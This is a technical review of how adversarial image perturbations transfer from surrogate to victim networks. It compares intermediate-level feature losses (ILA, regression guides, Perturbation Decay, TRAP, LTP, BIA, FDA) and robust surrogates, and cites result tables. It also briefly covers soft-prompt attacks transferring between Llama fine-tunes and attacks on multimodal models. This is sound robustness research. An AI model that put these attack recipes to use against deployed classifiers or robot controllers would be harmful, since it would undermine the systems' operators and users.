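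The pixel perturbations worked about as well on unseen networks as on the networks used to make them (the source networks), or slightly worse. The feature perturbations fooled the source networks but transferred little or not at all. Larger budgets made them stronger on the source networks without improving transfer, and using more networks didn't help. Layer 1 perturbations occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' features differ least at that layer. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the pixel attacks were easy, because the smallest budget was about four times the usual 16/255.

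Gupta and colleagues explain the difference with two networks that compute the same function in different internal coordinates. The first has features $\phi(x)$ and output $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second has features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and output weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two outputs are equal for every image, so any change to the pixels has the same effect on both. But adding the same vector $\delta$ to each network's features changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$.

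If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, the effect on the second network is usually tiny. The best $\delta$ of a given length against the first network points along $w$, and the share of its effect that reaches the second network is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. With $H$ features, this share has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt H$. It is negative half the time, which means the perturbation pushes the second network's output the wrong way. For 1,024 features, the standard deviation is about 0.03, and the chance that the share is above 0.1 or below −0.1 is at most 1.2%.

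An attacker who optimises pixels through a feature loss uses the surrogate's features to compute the loss but changes only the image, and the victim computes its own features from that image. In the example of the two equivalent networks, an image that shifts the first network's features by $u$ shifts the second's by $Q^{-1}u$, and both outputs change by the same amount. The image therefore transfers perfectly, even though adding $u$ directly to the second network's features would almost certainly fail.

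In Gupta and colleagues' terms, a feature loss produces a data-space attack, so their negative result doesn't apply to it. But their theory gives feature losses little support, because the perfect transfer depends on two networks agreeing on every possible image, including altered ones, which separately trained networks don't do.

Representation-space attacks transferred between models with a common origin. Gupta and colleagues took 13 versions of a Llama language model, all briefly fine-tuned from the same starting point, and attacked them with soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before the text's own vectors. These prompts transferred consistently between versions but rarely between independently developed models. The average cosine similarity between two models' features for the same text was above 0.9 for the related models and below 0.05 for the independent ones.

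A second similarity measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), separated the two groups less clearly. CKA scores how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was above 0.99 for the related models but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the independent ones. Rotating a network's features does not change CKA, so it equals 1 for the two equivalent networks above, even though a representation-space attack almost always fails between them. For a pixel attack, this insensitivity is an advantage, because rotating the victim's features does not affect whether the image transfers.

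### Predicting transfer from feature similarity

If shared features explain transfer, a tester should be able to predict how well an attack will carry over by comparing the two models' features. Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, report a moderate correlation of 0.56 in support of this idea, but the sign of the underlying figure indicates the opposite relationship.

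One study collected features from five convolutional networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, on three image datasets. For each pair of networks, it compressed the surrogate's features to a two-dimensional map, placed the victim's features on the same map, and measured the distance between the two sets of points. A distance of 0 means full overlap and 1 means the least possible overlap. The study then attacked with FGSM at about 8/255 and recorded the victim's accuracy. The correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.56.

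Dale and colleagues define low accuracy as success for the attack in their method section, but treat high accuracy as success when they discuss their main result. By their own definition, a negative correlation between accuracy and feature distance means that attacks did better between networks whose features were further apart, which is the opposite of what they conclude.

Neither interpretation holds when the datasets are considered separately. The table uses the 53 combinations of surrogate, victim and dataset that have both values listed, and gives a separate correlation for each dataset.

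| Images | Average feature distance | Average victim accuracy (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-Score (objects on varied backgrounds) | 0.27 | 92.5 | +0.39 |
| RESISC45 (aerial photographs) | 0.46 | 71.8 | +0.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 0.69 | 36.5 | −0.14 |

Most of the pooled correlation comes from differences between the datasets. The clothing pictures have the largest distances and the lowest accuracies, while the SI-Score pictures have the smallest distances and the highest accuracies. Within SI-Score, greater similarity goes with more successful attacks, but that result is based on only 17 pairs, and the other two datasets show almost no relationship.

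A larger comparison also found no dependable link between similarity and transfer. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, used CKA to compare 20 convolutional networks and transferred 14 attacks between them. The networks' average similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. No attack's transfer success tracked similarity consistently across all the models, and this held for several kinds of correlation coefficient.

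They trained a decision tree, a model that predicts by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, to estimate transfer success from the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. It was more than 90% accurate for two groups of attacks. But those attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 3 points, so guessing 93% every time would have done nearly as well. The success rates they report also look odd. Targeted attacks are normally much harder than untargeted ones, but with projected gradient descent (a close relative of I-FGSM), targeted attacks transferred 75% of the time and untargeted ones only 46%.

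CKA gives two models the same similarity score whichever one the attacker uses as the surrogate, so it cannot explain why transfer often works better in one direction than the other. Klause and Bunzel found that RegNet-X-32GF, a large network, was the easiest victim for all 14 attacks and the worst surrogate for eight of them. AlexNet, a small, old network, was the hardest victim for eight attacks and the best surrogate for eight.

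In their layer comparisons, the networks were most similar in the first layers, less similar in the middle and somewhat more similar again at the end. This complicates the case for attacking middle layers, although they may still be the best target.

Changing how similar two models' features are gives better evidence of its effect on transfer than correlating the two. *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes training pairs of networks with a penalty on the linear correlation between their features at a hidden layer. The penalty considerably reduced transfer between the two networks, although the reduction was smaller at larger perturbation budgets. This suggests that linearly related features contribute to transfer, as Lu and colleagues' argument requires. It doesn't show that ordinary differences in similarity between existing models are large enough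 to predict transfer usefully.

*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) nevertheless recommends using CKA to choose test surrogates. It advises organisations to use more than two, including at least one very similar to the model under test and at least one dissimilar. This is a sensible way to get variety, but the results above give little reason to expect the similar surrogate to produce the stronger attack.

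### Adversarially trained surrogates

An attacker might do better with a surrogate whose features many models share. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly, may produce one. It discourages the model from relying on patterns that a tiny pixel change can reverse, and the remaining patterns may be more common across models.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that attacks transfer best from surrogates trained to resist only very small changes. These surrogates slightly improved untargeted transfer and dramatically improved targeted transfer. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) extends this to feature losses. When the attacker altered an image to match chosen features, those features transferred to other networks better from slightly robust surrogates than from ordinary or more robust ones, even between convolutional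 networks and transformers. The suggested explanation is that an attack on an ordinary surrogate can succeed by changing a few fragile features that other models may lack, while a slightly robust surrogate forces the attack to change many features at once.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa tested the general idea on more models in *Defense That Attacks*. They prepared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures, then picked eight small surrogates and sixteen larger victims, with half of each group adversarially trained. They made adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the victims' average accuracy, so lower values mean better transfer.

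| Surrogate | Adversarially trained victims (%) | Ordinary victims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Ordinary | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better by 35 points against adversarially trained victims and by 6 points against ordinary ones. They also did better when attacks transferred between convolutional networks and transformers. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives different models similar features and therefore similar weaknesses. However, their attack used the output loss, so the experiment tests the choice of surrogate, not the choice of feature loss.

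In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum found nearly the opposite for ordinary victims. They ran nine attacks on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, using defended surrogates from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. One was the Beyond ImageNet Attack, which uses a cosine feature loss. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the victims' error rate.

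| Surrogate | Nine attacks, undefended victims | Nine attacks, defended victims | Feature attack, undefended victims | Feature attack, defended victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.21 | 1.70 | 26.32 | 0.95 |
| Defended, least robust | 5.36 | 3.41 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Defended, median | 8.16 | 4.22 | 0.38 | −0.20 |
| Defended, most robust | 7.75 | 4.38 | 0.04 | −0.10 |

On average, defended surrogates helped against defended victims but were far worse against undefended ones. They were nearly useless against both when used with the feature attack. That attack was among the weakest of the nine, so its result may reflect the method more than feature losses in general, but it is a reason not to assume that a robust surrogate always helps.

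The perturbation budget probably explains part of the disagreement. Fenaux and colleagues limited the attacker to changes of 4/255, the size at which RobustBench rates its ImageNet models and which the defended surrogates are meant to withstand. An attack that barely affects the surrogate has little effect to transfer to other models. Awad and colleagues allowed changes four times as large.

The degree of robustness may matter too. One of the nine attacks, LGV, keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate before using it, which Fenaux and colleagues think may undo some of the defence. With the median defended surrogate on CIFAR-10, LGV raised undefended victims' error rate by 85.9 points, while no other attack raised it by more than 23.9. This fits the 2021 finding that slightly robust surrogates work better than strongly robust ones, though nobody measured how robust the retrained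 surrogates were. Fenaux and colleagues also tested ten defended surrogates against defended victims and found no clear relationship between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer success. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, and ten models are too few to detect a moderate effect.

Adversarially training a large robot-control model would be very expensive, so Lu and colleagues imitate a robust surrogate instead. While optimising the patch, they repeatedly add a small perturbation that counteracts the patch's effect on the features. However, removing this step changed the robots' task success by less than one point.

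*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* suggests that attacks transfer poorly from ordinary surrogates to defended victims because the surrogates are sensitive to too many pixels, which leads the attacker to make changes in places that the victim smooths over or ignores. It also shows that changing only the surrogate can produce high success rates under the usual 16/255 protocol. Two feature losses are therefore comparable only when the attacker uses the same surrogate for both.

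## Does transfer depend on how far features move or in which direction?

Squared and absolute error reward any large feature shift, even one that barely affects the victim model. Several attacks therefore add a guide, which is a direction in the surrogate's feature space that the attacker has some reason to think will also harm other models. These attacks differ in how strictly they follow the guide and how much they reward a large shift.

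### A first attack supplies the guide

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, took the guide from an ordinary attack. Their Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) has two stages:

1. The attacker runs an output-loss attack, such as I-FGSM, on the surrogate. The feature shift it produces at a chosen layer becomes the guide, $w$.
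2. The attacker starts again from the clean image and maximises the dot product of the new feature shift $u$ with the guide.

The dot product combines length and direction:

$$u\cdot w = \lVert u\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert\cos\omega$$

where $\omega$ is the angle between the shift and the guide. This cosine compares two shifts, whereas cosine distance compares the altered features with the clean ones. The gradient of the dot product with respect to the altered features is always $w$, so the second stage can start at the clean image.

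Huang and colleagues reasoned that I-FGSM's direction is probably not the best one for transfer but is a fair stand-in, since I-FGSM transfers far better than random noise. The budget limits how far the pixels can move but does not directly limit how far the features move. The second stage can therefore follow I-FGSM's direction less closely in order to shift the features farther.

Suppose the guide is $(2,0)$. The table compares four possible shifts.

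| Feature shift | Squared error | Dot product with guide | Cosine with guide | Length relative to guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| (4, 3) | 25 | 8 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| (3, 4) | 25 | 6 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| (0, 6) | 36 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Squared error is highest for $(0,6)$, which does not move along the guide. The dot product is highest for $(4,3)$. It is equal for $(3,0)$ and $(3,4)$ because both move three units along the guide.

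Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of I-FGSM with 10 steps of I-FGSM followed by 10 of the second stage, using CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 surrogate and a budget of about 4/255. Replacing the last 10 I-FGSM steps with the second stage lowered accuracy from 44.4% to 27.5% on SENet-18, from 45.8% to 27.7% on DenseNet-121, and from 58.6% to 35.8% on GoogLeNet.

A guide can be useful even if the attack that produced it hardly transfers. DeepFool, which looks for roughly the smallest change that fools the surrogate, left SENet-18 with 87.4% accuracy. With DeepFool's shift as the guide, accuracy fell to 43.7%, though part of that drop probably comes from using budget that DeepFool did not use.

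Conversely, an attack that transfers better may be a worse guide for ILA. In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) attacked ten ImageNet networks from a ResNet-50 surrogate with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). On its own, MI-FGSM transferred 34.9% of the time and I-FGSM 25.3%. When used to guide ILA, MI-FGSM gave a success rate of 54.4% and I-FGSM 56.5%. On CIFAR-100, ILA also did better when guided by 10 steps of I-FGSM than by 100, even though I-FGSM itself transferred better with more steps. Li and colleagues suggest that the early steps overfit the surrogate less.

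Huang and colleagues also tried guiding ILA with the shift from a perturbation that fooled all four networks in their experiment, instead of I-FGSM's shift. ILA then transferred substantially better. A real attacker could not compute this shift without access to the victim models, but the test shows how much direction matters when the loss stays the same.

### Weighting length against direction

The flexible version of ILA separates the two goals and gives length a weight, $\alpha$:

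$$\alpha\,\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert} + \frac{u\cdot w}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

In the example above, $(3,0)$ scores $1.5\alpha + 1$ and $(4,3)$ scores $2.5\alpha + 0.8$, so the longer shift scores higher when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2. When $\alpha$ exceeds 1.6, $(0,6)$ scores highest of the four, and the guide no longer influences the choice.

With the best settings for each attack, the flexible loss beat the dot product by about one percentage point. It left accuracy at 26.6% rather than 27.7% on DenseNet-121, 34.7% rather than 35.8% on GoogLeNet and 26.3% rather than 27.5% on SENet-18. However, the best $\alpha$ differed from model to model, and Huang and colleagues had to tune it heavily before the flexible loss helped at all. They regard the plain dot product as the version that works without tuning. An attacker who cannot test images on the victim model would have to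 choose $\alpha$ using a stand-in model, and might lose the small advantage.

### Learning the guide from every step

ILA uses only the end point of the first attack. Li and colleagues used the whole path. At each of its $p$ steps they recorded the feature shift $u_t$ and the surrogate's output loss $\ell_t$, then fitted a linear function that predicts the loss from the shift:

$$w = \arg\min_{w}\;\sum_{t=0}^{p}\big(w\cdot u_t - \ell_t\big)^2 + \rho\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

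This is ridge regression. A layer has far more features than the attack has steps, so without the penalty $\rho$ many different guides would fit the data perfectly. The second stage then maximises $u\cdot w$, as in ILA. When $\rho$ is very large, the guide points along $\sum_t \ell_t u_t$, the sum of the recorded shifts weighted by the loss each one caused. If the attacker records only the final step, this direction is the same as that of ILA's guide.

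In *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, Guo, Li, Zuo and Chen extended the method and tested separately whether length and direction matter. They used a ResNet-50 surrogate, ten other ImageNet networks as victims and 5,000 images. The table gives average transfer success at three perturbation budgets.

| Second stage | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
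| None (I-FGSM only) | 11.7 | 27.5 | 48.4 |
| Dot product, ILA's guide | 27.3 | 60.0 | 87.5 |
| Dot product, ridge regression guide | 30.6 | 63.4 | 88.6 |
| Normalised shift, ridge regression guide | 14.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Dot product, guide fitted to random pixel noise | 6.8 | 21.3 | 51.1 |
| Dot product, guide fitted to random feature noise | 4.2 | 12.3 | 35.0 |

Normalising the shift divides it by its length, so the loss depends only on the shift's direction. Normalisation removed most of the benefit of the second stage, and at the two larger budgets the attack did worse than plain I-FGSM. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised I-FGSM's success by 21 points but the normalised attack's by only 6, as one would expect if the loss does not reward using the larger budget.

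Guo and colleagues also found a positive correlation between the length of the feature shift and transfer success, across attacks and when they varied the regression penalties. The correlation does not prove that length is the cause, because changing the penalty also changes the guide's direction. The normalised attack is stronger evidence because it directly removes the reward for length.

Results with their random guides show that moving features further is not enough to improve transfer. At 8/255, these guides moved features by an average of up to 2,078, compared with 1,921 for I-FGSM, but the resulting images transferred less often. At 16/255, however, the guide fitted to pixel noise slightly outperformed I-FGSM. That guide is better described as poor than as random, because the regression still uses how much each noisy image raised the loss. The guide therefore contains some information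 about which directions are harmful, and at 8/255 its images fooled the surrogate 91% of the time.

A guide that used only a few features also did worse. Guo and colleagues tried a regression penalty that sets many of the guide's entries to zero. As they increased the penalty from 0.05 to 1.0, transfer success at 8/255 fell from 50.1% to 32.0%. Combining ten randomly started runs of the first attack made the data more varied and raised the success of their best regression method from 64.0% to 66.1%.

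### The cost of straying from the guide

When the guide points along the first axis, the dot product scores the feature shifts $(3,0)$ and $(3,4)$ equally. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* tested whether such shifts do equal harm, using CIFAR-10 and two VGG-19 networks that shared their layers up to the attacked layer and differed after it. Among shifts that extended equally far along the guide, those that deviated more from it raised the victim network's loss less. Along any fixed direction, longer shifts did more damage to both networks.

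The shift ILA produced had a cosine of about 0.90 with the guide, an angle of roughly 26 degrees. Even this small deviation weakened the attack, since shorter shifts exactly along the guide did more damage. The test separates the effects of length and direction well, but transfer is easy here because the surrogate and victim compute identical features at the attacked layer. Some of the shifts may also be impossible to produce with any image inside the perturbation budget.

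Their solution, Intermediate-Level Perturbation Decay (ILPD), needs no separate guide. Let $c$ be the part of the surrogate after layer $k$, so that $f(x) = c(\phi_k(x))$, and let $z$ be the clean features. The attack solves

$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell\Big(c\big(z + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,u\big),\, y\Big)$$

With $\gamma = 10$, the surrogate's later layers receive only a tenth of the feature shift, so the attacker has to find a direction in which even that tenth raises the loss. The finished image produces the full shift, which is ten times as long and in the same direction. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary output-loss attack.

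In a direct comparison, Perturbation Decay moved features a shorter distance than ILA but produced a higher loss on the victim model (4.54 versus 4.08). This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so the typical probability was about 1.1% under Perturbation Decay and 1.7% under ILA.

The next table gives average transfer success in the main experiments.

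| Victims | I-FGSM (%) | Regression guide (%) | Perturbation Decay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 ImageNet models, budget 8/255 | 22.4 | 47.0 | 57.1 |
| The four vision transformers among them | 4.3 | 14.3 | 23.5 |
| Seven CIFAR-10 models, budget 4/255 | 48.6 | 58.9 | 62.8 |

Perturbation Decay beat the regression guide, the next-best method, by 10.1 points on ImageNet and 3.9 on CIFAR-10. The researchers added random noise to the images during the attack because the other feature attacks also used random changes. The gain over I-FGSM is therefore not due to the decay alone. Every value of $\gamma$ above 1 that they tried beat $\gamma = 1$. The best $\gamma$ was 10 on ImageNet, the largest they tested, and about 3.3 on CIFAR-10.

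### Keeping the two models' gradients aligned

The researchers also investigated why showing the surrogate a weaker shift should help transfer. If the surrogate and victim had the same gradient at every step, an attack on one would work equally well on the other. They measured the cosine similarity between the two models' pixel gradients for ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. Under I-FGSM, the gradients grew less similar after the first few steps.

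To find the cause, they replaced two parts of the surrogate's gradient with the victim's: the pattern of active units in the later layers, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores, which depends only on the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Either replacement made the attack transfer much better. Using the victim's probabilities helped more in the early steps, and using its pattern of active units helped slightly more by the end.

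The probabilities matter because the surrogate misclassifies the image before the victim does. After a few steps, the surrogate may assign high probability to a wrong class while the victim still classifies the image correctly, so the two models' gradients point in different directions. This may make their predictions diverge further. Under Perturbation Decay, the surrogate's later layers receive features closer to the clean ones, so its predictions are less wrong and probably closer to the victim's.

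The measurements fit this explanation. Perturbation Decay kept the gradients more similar than I-FGSM did, especially after the first 20 steps, and its success rate was 4 points higher at step 100. All the networks in this test had the same architecture, so the test doesn't show how much alignment contributes to transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer.

### A guide that moves

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Transferable and Robust Adversarial Perturbation Generation*, argued that ILA's guide is useful for the first steps of the second stage but goes out of date. Their attack, TRAP, runs a few steps of MI-FGSM and then maximises ILA's flexible loss while updating the guide:

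$$w_t = (1-\beta)\,u_{t-1} + \beta\,w_{t-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, the guide is a running average of the attack's own recent shifts. At first it equals the current shift, so the cosine term is at its maximum and only the length term has any effect. Later, the cosine term discourages sudden turns but allows the attack to drift away from its original direction.

Each of five ImageNet networks served in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other four, with a budget of 16/255 and $\alpha = 0.8$. The table shows transfer success averaged over the 20 surrogate-target pairs and includes Zhou and colleagues' TAP for comparison.

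| Attack | Average transfer success (%) |
|---|---|
| TAP, all layers | 63.7 |
| TAP, one layer | 76.4 |
| ILA, fixed guide | 75.5 |
| ILA, moving guide | 77.9 |
| Regression, fixed guide | 77.6 |
| Regression, moving guide | 79.2 |

Moving the guide added 2.4 points to ILA and 1.6 to the regression attack. On Inception-v3, it produced longer feature shifts in the middle layers than a fixed guide. Single-layer TAP has no explicit guide, yet it beat ILA on average and for four of the five surrogates. TAP's output loss also steers the attack towards harmful directions, which may be why a separate guide added so little.

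The full version of TRAP also randomly shifts, rotates, rescales and shears the image during the attack, so its best results cannot be credited to the feature loss. After 300 steps from a ResNet-101 surrogate, TRAP fooled Inception-v3 93.0% of the time. An output-loss attack that randomly resized and padded the image reached 93.5%, and ILA reached 75.1%. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark also ranks TRAP and Perturbation Decay well above ILA and the 2020 regression attack.

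### Why length helps only in a useful direction

A simple model explains most of these results. Suppose the victim's loss rises by $q\cdot u$ when the surrogate's features shift by $u$. The vector $q$ is the direction that harms the victim most, which the attacker does not know. The rise is

$$q\cdot u = \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos\psi$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the shift and $q$. Doubling the length of the shift doubles its effect, whatever that effect is. At less than 90 degrees a longer shift does more damage, at 90 degrees it does nothing, and beyond that it makes the victim more likely to be right. This is why length went with transfer among attacks that had good guides, and why long shifts from poor guides could do worse than I-FGSM. It also explains why rewarding direction alone failed.

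However, the model does not explain why straying from the guide weakens the attack. If the guide pointed along $q$, the shifts $(3,0)$ and $(3,4)$ would do equal harm. The Perturbation Decay experiment found that they don't, so either the guide is not quite parallel to $q$ or the loss does not respond linearly. Both are likely. The first attack searched for a shift that gave a high loss, and moving sideways from such a point usually lowers the loss.

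The 2022 finding that longer shifts transfer better is compatible with the 2023 finding that a shorter shift transferred better. The regression attacks lengthened shifts along broadly useful directions, while Perturbation Decay found a better direction, which more than made up for its shorter shift. The two methods are also mathematically related. As $\gamma$ grows, Perturbation Decay's objective approaches a dot product between the shift and the gradient of the loss at the clean features, so the method becomes an attack with a fixed guide.

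The 2023 analysis suggests that ILA's guide is approximately this gradient. This assumes that I-FGSM moves the features parallel to the gradient, but pixel changes need not move them in that direction.

It is still unclear how much length contributes when the victim has different features. Only one of these experiments varied length while holding direction fixed, and it used two networks with shared early layers. The comparisons on independently trained victims either changed length and direction together or removed the reward for length.

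Whether a direction is useful also depends on the pair of models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Attacks transferred 98% of the time when the training data led models to arrange their features similarly, 33% in an intermediate case, and 5% when the data's features were uncorrelated and the arrangements differed. A guide learned from one surrogate can therefore work very well on some victim models but hardly at all on others.

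### Choosing the layer

All of these attacks need a layer at which to measure or reduce the shift. Huang and colleagues proposed a way to choose it using only the surrogate:

1. Run ILA once for each candidate layer.
2. For each run, measure the length of the final feature shift at every layer and divide it by the length of the first attack's shift there.
3. Plot these ratios against depth and choose the latest layer whose run still produces a peak.

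With I-FGSM as the first attack, the rule picked the best layer for nine of 12 pairs of CIFAR-10 networks. The other three pairs all had GoogLeNet as the surrogate, and for them the chosen layer left victim accuracy at most 1.3 points higher than the best layer did.

Their explanation is that using a deeper layer has both advantages and disadvantages. At later layers, I-FGSM's shift is closer to the shift that fools all four networks, so it is a better guide. This fits their finding that using the shift that fools all four networks as the guide helped most at early layers. The layers after the chosen one are also closer to linear, which suits a dot product. Near the output, however, the surrogate's boundary between classes is simpler than the boundary that different networks share, and the attack becomes too specific to the surrogate. ILA's performance fell less sharply at late layers when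 they added three layers with nonlinear activations near the end of ResNet-18 than when they added three purely linear ones.

Better guides do not seem to change which layer is best. Li and colleagues found that ILA and their regression attack worked best at the same layer, and that both beat I-FGSM even at their worst layer. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that ILA did best in the middle of Inception-v3 and poorly at both ends, whether the guide was fixed or moving. Their results also suggest that attacking every layer at once is a poor way to avoid choosing a layer, since restricting TAP to one layer raised its average success by almost 13 points.

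Perturbation Decay is much less sensitive to the choice of layer. With a ResNet-50 surrogate on ImageNet, it averaged more than 53% at each of the first eleven positions, starting from the first layer. The output loss may explain this, because the attacker can use it to identify which changes matter even at a layer whose features are only edges and colours.

Middle layers are not best for every attack or architecture. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (2024) describes an attack that adds random noise to the surrogate's features while computing the gradient. The attack worked best with noise at the first layer for all four convolutional surrogates, while the best position varied among four transformers. Noise at the first layer acts much like a random change to the image, so the result provides little evidence about where to measure a feature distance.

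*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) is more relevant because it studies attacks on the features themselves. With DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, attacks on the last layer were the most effective and attacks on middle layers the least. The tasks in this comparison were built on the attacked model, so the results measure white-box strength, and a late layer that is best for white-box attacks can still transfer poorly.

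An attacker with several surrogates can also compare them to choose layers. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), which concerns targeted attacks on models that handle both images and text, compares the gradient from each candidate layer with one from the surrogates' final layers. It favours layers whose gradients are consistent with that one and avoids neighbouring layers that add little new information. Like Huang and colleagues' rule, this method needs no access to the victim.

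## Which distance works best for making a model fail to recognise an image?

No distance is clearly best for untargeted attacks. Squared error does best in a large benchmark of attack generators, while cosine distance has the better record in direct comparisons. Absolute error has the least evidence behind it. A firmer ranking isn't possible because attacks that use different distances nearly always differ in something else too, such as the surrogate, the layer or how the attacker produces the image.

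Five attacks show the range of choices. The oldest is TAP, by Zhou and colleagues. The Feature Disruptive Attack (*FDA*; Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) compares two groups of features instead of measuring a distance from the clean image. The other three train a generator. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (LTP) uses squared error, and the Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA), by Zhang and colleagues, uses cosine distance. dSVA, which Wu, Tan and colleagues introduced in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, applies cosine distance to two transformers at once.

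| Attack | Feature loss | Layer | Treatment of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (2018) | Euclidean distance | All, summed | Compresses large values |
| FDA (2019) | Log ratio of two lengths | After every nonlinear function, summed | Splits them at the mean for each position |
| LTP (2021) | Squared error | One middle layer | None |
| BIA (2022) | Cosine distance | One middle layer | Only the division by length inside the cosine |
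| dSVA (2025) | Cosine distance, averaged over two surrogates | Layer 10 of each transformer | Weights each patch by attention |

### How the five losses treat the features

LTP has the simplest loss. The generator maximises

$$\lVert \phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x)\rVert_F^2$$

where the subscript $F$ means that every entry of the difference is squared and added up, as in $D_2$. Nothing rescales the features first, so the most active ones can dominate. The generator tends to learn faint, regular patterns that change the activity of a few filters and suppress or spare the rest. This is what one would expect from squared error, which pushes hardest on the features that have already moved furthest.

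TAP compresses large feature values, which spreads the attack's effort across more features. With a square root, for example, raising one feature from 0 to 1 counts as much as raising another from 100 to 121. LTP also lacks TAP's output loss and smoothness term. It trains a generator on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and then uses it to alter any new image in a single pass, whereas TAP optimises each image separately.

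BIA, like LTP, has no output loss. Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG-16 and VGG-19 after the third pooling layer, ResNet-152 at a layer labelled Conv3.8, and DenseNet-169 after its second dense block.

dSVA's surrogates are two vision transformers that learned without labels. DINO learned by contrasting whole images, which favours overall shape, and MAE learned by filling in hidden patches, which favours texture. Instead of a layer's final output, Wu and colleagues used the keys of DINO and the queries of MAE, two sets of vectors that a transformer compares to decide how much each patch should influence the others. The generator minimises

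$$\tfrac12\cos\!\big(S_1\odot\phi_1(x),\,S_1\odot\phi_1(x')\big)+\tfrac12\cos\!\big(S_2\odot\phi_2(x),\,S_2\odot\phi_2(x')\big)$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the DINO and MAE features. $S_1$ and $S_2$ hold one weight per patch, which is larger where the transformer pays more attention, and $\odot$ multiplies each patch's features by its weight.

Wu and colleagues multiply these weights by 100. Apart from rounding, this has no effect, because cosine distance ignores a factor common to a whole vector. For the same reason, the weights themselves matter only if the attacker computes one cosine over all the patches together. If the attacker computed a separate cosine for each patch, that patch's weight would cancel.

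FDA uses the clean image only to sort the features. At each position in a layer, it compares every clean feature with the mean across channels. Features above the mean form the high group, which Ganeshan and colleagues treat as evidence for the current prediction, and the rest form the low group. The attack then maximises

$$\log\lVert z'_{\text{low}}\rVert-\log\lVert z'_{\text{high}}\rVert$$

summed over all the layers it uses. Ganeshan and colleagues admit that high activity does not always support the prediction, but found the approximation good enough. They also tried the median and other dividing lines, and the mean worked best.

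Suppose the clean features are $(4,3,1)$. Their mean is 2.67, so the high group is $(4,3)$, with length 5, and the low group is $(1)$. The clean FDA score is $\log(1/5)$, or about −1.61. Raising the third feature to 5 brings the score to 0, and so does shrinking the first two to 0.8 and 0.6. Doubling all three features leaves the score unchanged, although the squared error is 26. FDA therefore resembles cosine distance in that it ignores overall scale and can be increased by erasing old features as well as adding new ones. Unlike cosine distance, it has a nonzero gradient at the clean image.

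### Feature losses against output losses

These attacks differ in many ways, so it is fairer to compare how much each improves on an output loss under the same conditions. LTP, BIA and dSVA all take their generator design from an earlier attack, CDA, which trains the generator with a loss on the surrogate's class scores.

*Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* reports results for five ImageNet networks, each used in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other four, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. Attacks using squared error changed the victim's predicted label 86.8% of the time on average, compared with 76.5% for CDA, and did better on 19 of the 20 pairs of networks. They also did better when the generator was trained on paintings instead of ImageNet photographs, averaging 87.8% compared with 76.8%, though those two averages include attacks on the surrogates themselves.

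In their 2018 competition entry, Dong and colleagues tested the only generator here that used absolute error, and found that a loss on the two highest output probabilities transferred far better. The gap widened when they added random noise to the altered images during training. The output loss then changed 90% of unseen models' predictions, while absolute error changed 55%.

This does not show that absolute error is worse than squared error. Dong and colleagues measured absolute error just before the last pooling layer, whereas LTP uses a middle layer, on the grounds that late features are too specific to one network to transfer well. The two experiments also used different output losses and budgets.

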